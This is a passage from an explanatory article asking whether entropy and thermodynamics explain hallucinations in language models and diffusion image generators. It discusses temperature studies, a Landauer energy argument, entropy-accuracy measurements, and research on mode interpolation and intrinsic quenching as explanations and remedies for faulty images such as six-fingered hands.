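A hallucination is plausible and usually consists of tokens to which the model assigns high probability, whereas a reader can see at once that a string of unrelated words is not an answer. The "sensible" token in the calculation above could begin a false date without changing any of the numbers. Guesses at an unknown birthday are almost always wrong even at temperatures well below any transition to nonsense.

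*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* recorded the temperature at which each originally correct answer became wrong more than half the time. This temperature varied from fact to fact, and numerical facts stayed correct at higher temperatures than others. If truth had a critical temperature, correct answers should instead fail together as the temperature passed it. Answers with higher initial entropy tended to fail at lower temperatures, but the correlation was only −0.48 on average and −0.24 for GPT-4o-mini.

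In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Their questions covered programming, mathematics and what characters in a story believe. At temperature zero, a model is either always right or always wrong on a given question. On questions the model got right at temperature zero, accuracy usually fell steadily as the temperature rose. On the others, accuracy typically rose from zero to a single peak and then declined. For some of these, a little randomness was enough to move the model off its wrong answer. A small rise in temperature can therefore create errors on one question and remove them on another.

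In *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, Johnson and Huo (2025) treat a simplified attention head as a physical system and derive a formula for the point at which a reply tips from correct to misleading. That point depends on the prompt and on biases from training. Such a formula may predict when one kind of output replaces another, but someone still has to label which kind is true.

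Even the link between temperature and entropy is less simple than in physics. Raising the temperature always makes the next-token probabilities more even if the scores stay fixed, but *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) constructs a toy language model in which raising the temperature lowers the entropy of the whole output. Suppose, similarly, that a model asked for someone's birthday first chooses between giving a date, with probability 0.9, and saying "I don't know". If it gives a date, all 365 are equally likely. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 reduces the chance of a date to 0.75, so the entropy of the reply falls from 8.1 to 7.2 bits, and false dates become less common. If the model had instead abstained with probability 0.9 at temperature 1, the same change would have raised both the entropy and the share of false dates.

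### What a false sentence costs in energy

Computers do have to obey thermodynamics. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

minimum heat = kT ln 2

Erasing a stored bit that may be 0 or 1 leaves it with one fixed value. This lowers the memory's entropy by one bit, so the entropy of its surroundings must rise by at least that much. At 27 degrees Celsius, this releases a minimum of about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Experimenters confirmed the principle in 2012.

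Gamal Eldin applies Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing information, to language models. That minimum is the same for a wrong token as for a right one. The number of operations needed to produce a token depends on the network's design and the length of the text so far, not on the values being computed. A true token and a false one therefore take the same energy to produce.

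This is a deduction from how the software works, and Gamal Eldin didn't measure the energy used by individual replies. The deduction leaves out the slight differences in the power real processors draw for different patterns of bits, but there is no evident reason why those differences would depend on whether a sentence is true.

The physical minimum is also too small to influence what a model writes. Erasing the 8.51 bits that distinguish 365 dates requires at least 2.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. If an A100 produced 50 tokens a second, each token would use 8 joules, more than 10²⁰ times as much. The processor therefore releases far more heat than the second law requires, whichever date the model prints.

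### Uncertainty that describes and uncertainty that regulates

Based on this argument, Gamal Eldin distinguishes between two roles for uncertainty. Uncertainty is descriptive if it carries information about a system's errors, and regulatory if it also changes the system's state or energy use. For example, a thermometer describes the temperature of a room, while a thermostat connected to a boiler regulates it.

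Gamal Eldin's definitions are based on the error signal, a discrepancy the system can compute itself, such as the difference between its prediction and what it then observes. They can't use the true error because a model in use has no access to the right answer. The system is "informationally coupled" if the signal affects how its state changes, and "energetically coupled" if a larger signal makes it use more energy on average.

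During training, a language model has only informational coupling. A bad prediction changes the parameters, but computing and storing the change takes the same energy however large the error is. After training, the parameters are fixed, so neither of Gamal Eldin's two kinds of coupling remains. Two candidate tokens with scores of 0 and 0 give an entropy of 0.693 nats, and scores of 4.6 and 0 give 0.056 nats, but the computation takes the same energy. Even if entropy identified every false answer, it would not change the parameters or the energy used. Software can use entropy to withhold high-entropy answers, but the regulation then comes from outside the model.

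Gamal Eldin contrasts this with Friston's account of the brain, in which wrong predictions use metabolic energy and confabulation therefore takes a lot of it. This evidently doesn't prevent confabulation, since people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, sincerely report events that never happened.

The argument explains why the hardware doesn't prevent false answers, but not why the model produces them. A model with neither coupling still answers many questions correctly.

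### Entropy and accuracy in four models

Gamal Eldin also measured whether average token entropy rises as tasks get harder. Three Llama models each attempted 18 physics tasks in three groups of six. The easiest needed only textbook results, such as the orbital period of a planet four times as far from the Sun as the Earth. Others changed a law, for instance by making gravity weaken with the cube of distance. The hardest used conditions that the training text is very unlikely to cover, such as a space with five dimensions. In the larger test, GPT-4o-mini attempted 1,000 mathematics problems at each of three levels. The table gives average token entropy in nats, with accuracy in brackets:

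| Model | Easiest | Middle | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.339 (67%) | 0.361 (17%) | 0.357 (17%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.360 (67%) | 0.354 (0%) | 0.332 (17%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.091 (100%) | 0.103 (67%) | 0.102 (17%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.172 (95.0%) | 0.167 (81.9%) | 0.186 (61.8%) |

Accuracy varied widely within each model while average entropy barely changed. The largest Llama model had much lower entropy than the smaller ones at every level, yet all three solved only one of the six hardest tasks.

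Each group has six tasks, so a single answer changes the accuracy by 17 points. Failing to detect a difference in entropy also doesn't show that there is none, so Gamal Eldin also tested whether the averages were equal to within 0.10 nats. Only the 70B model passed all three comparisons. For the smaller models, the samples were too small to reliably detect differences below about 0.12 to 0.19 nats. The test is lenient for the 70B model, because 0.10 nats is about as large as that model's entropy. The data are still consistent with a rise of about 40 per cent between its easiest and middle tasks.

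Gamal Eldin acknowledges several other limits. Averaging over whole replies dilutes the signal from the answer, the calculation uses only the ten most probable tokens at each step, and the larger test covers only mathematics. Most importantly, the averages can hide the differences between right and wrong answers that studies of detectors have found.

An earlier version of the paper claimed that entropy gives no signal about individual errors. Gamal Eldin withdrew that claim in the November 2026 revision, and the energy argument doesn't depend on it.

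### When a model spends more energy on hard questions

Gamal Eldin considers reasoning models the strongest objection. They often write more before answering a hard question, and every extra token uses energy. A 10,000-token reply needs at least ten times as much computation as a 1,000-token one. If a model reasons for longer when it is uncertain, its uncertainty affects how much energy it uses.

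Gamal Eldin replies that the parameters still don't change and that each operation still uses the same amount of energy. The model performs more operations because it was trained to, and the hardware does not penalise errors. But Gamal Eldin calls this behaviour a weak analogue of coupling, says that researchers should measure it, and leaves open whether correcting an error partway through a reply counts as a limited form of regulation.

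The reply depends on what counts as the system's state. Gamal Eldin's definition covers the parameters and any persistent memory, but not the text written so far. A doubt that the model expresses early in its reasoning can change what it writes later, so if the definition included that text, uncertainty would sometimes count as regulating the output.

A model can use more energy by reasoning for longer and hallucinate more, which counts against the physical version of the entropy claim. Longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model lacks, such as a person's birthday, and Zhao, Hooi and Ng found that it sometimes led models to give false answers to questions they had otherwise declined to answer.

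### How image models turn noise into order

The entropy claim might seem to fit image generators better. Many AI-generated images come from diffusion models, which a 2015 paper by Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced by adapting ideas from thermodynamics. These models turn random noise into an ordered picture, and they make recognisable errors, such as a hand with six fingers.

In training, software adds random noise to real images in many small steps, until only noise is left. A network learns to estimate the noise in each damaged image. To create a new image, the software starts from pure noise and uses the network's estimates to remove it step by step.

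These estimates also give the score function, which is unrelated to a language model's token scores. For any noisy image, the score function gives a direction of small changes that would make the image more probable, and how steeply the probability rises in that direction. The software moves the image in that direction at each step.

Correct and faulty images both become more ordered during generation. An image of a hand with five fingers and one with six fingers start from the same kind of noise, go through the same number of steps and end up as clean pictures. The increase in order therefore can't explain the extra finger.

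Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, define hallucination differently, as a generated image that has practically no chance of occurring in the distribution the training images came from. A six-fingered hand meets that definition, but a sentence with the wrong birthday may not, because it looks like the sentences in the training text.

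### Why an extra finger appears

Aithal and colleagues trained a diffusion model on simple black-and-white pictures with three columns. The first column could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with a probability of one half. No training picture contained the same shape twice, but about 5 per cent of the generated pictures did.

To find the cause, the researchers trained a model on single numbers instead of pictures. The training set had 50,000 numbers in tight clusters around 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Some of the 100 million numbers the model generated fell in the empty gaps between clusters. They call this mode interpolation, because a mode is a peak in the data and the model fills in between neighbouring peaks. It became rarer with more training data, more denoising steps or a wider gap. In a grid of 25 clusters, it occurred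 only between nearest neighbours.

Numbers land in the gaps because the network's estimate of the score function is too smooth. Halfway between the clusters at 1 and 2, the true score changes direction abruptly. At 1.49 it is about −189, a strong push towards 1, and at 1.51 it is about +189, an equal push towards 2. A neural network tends to learn smooth functions, so it replaces this jump with a slope. The push is weak near the middle of the slope, and a number there may still be in the gap when the denoising ends. When the researchers used the true score instead of the network's estimate, no numbers landed in the gaps.

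For pictures, the interpolation seems to happen in the network's internal representation rather than among the pixels. There, pictures with two squares lay between those with a square in one position and those with a square in another. The researchers also trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands, and it generated hands with missing or extra fingers. They attribute these errors to interpolation too, but they couldn't test that by substituting the true score, because nobody knows the true score for photographs.

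During generation, the network's estimate of the finished image normally settles in the later steps, but for faulty samples it kept changing. By filtering out samples whose estimates varied too much, Aithal and colleagues removed about 95 per cent of the faulty samples in the artificial data sets while keeping 95 to 98 per cent of the others. For images of hands, they removed 80 per cent of the faulty samples and kept 81 per cent of the others.

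Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, varied the smoothness directly. Limiting the size of the network's parameters made the score smoother and increased hallucinations, as did using less training data. Training the network to learn a less smooth score reduced them by up to about 25 per cent. They also prove a lower bound on the density that a model gives to an unrealistic point:

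density ≥ C × exp(−Sδ − Lδ² / 2)

C is the density at the edge of the realistic region, δ is the distance from that edge, and S is the maximum strength of the score. L is the fastest rate at which the score can change, so a smoother score has a smaller L. With S = 2 and δ = 1, reducing L from 10 to 2 raises the bound about 55-fold.

In this account, the model's distribution is too spread out and gives probability to regions where the data has none. This resembles excess entropy more than a drive against entropy.

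Smoothing can also be useful. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, shows that it can explain how diffusion models create images that aren't in their training set. When the training points lie along a line, a smoothed score produces new points between them on the same line. These new points may be valid examples, and *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) also notes that not every interpolation is a hallucination. The same mechanism can therefore produce a valid new hand or a hand with six fingers, depending on whether the points between the training examples correspond to realistic images.

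### Removing faults by "cooling" the image

Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* that interpolation may be only part of the explanation. They measure an image's local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways the model could vary it. A hand's pose or skin tone can vary, but its number of fingers shouldn't. Faulty hands had a higher dimension than correct ones, and this measure distinguished the two better than Aithal and colleagues' did.

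Their remedy treats the dimension as an energy and pushes the image towards lower values during the last part of denoising. They call it intrinsic quenching, by analogy with rapid cooling. The table gives the percentage of faulty samples, which human annotators judged in every case except the clusters of points:

| Type of sample | Ordinary generation | With quenching |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | 29.3 | 9.0 |
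| Human faces | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| Animal faces | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Handwritten digits | 37.3 | 10.2 |
| Simple shapes | 25.8 | 9.4 |
| Points in 25 clusters | 20.2 | 8.9 |

The difference for animal faces is within the margin of error. Quenching moves samples towards the peaks of the model's distribution, which normally makes them less varied. If a push towards order caused these faults, quenching should have made them more common, but they became rarer.

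When Sobieski and colleagues applied the cooling correction to every sample, it squeezed the points too tightly into their clusters, so the final method skips samples whose dimension is already low. Other researchers have found that an unusually low dimension is a sign of images copied from the training set. In a small test on Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator, quenching reduced the share of faulty hands from 77 to 53 per cent, but the researchers found no single setting that worked for every image.
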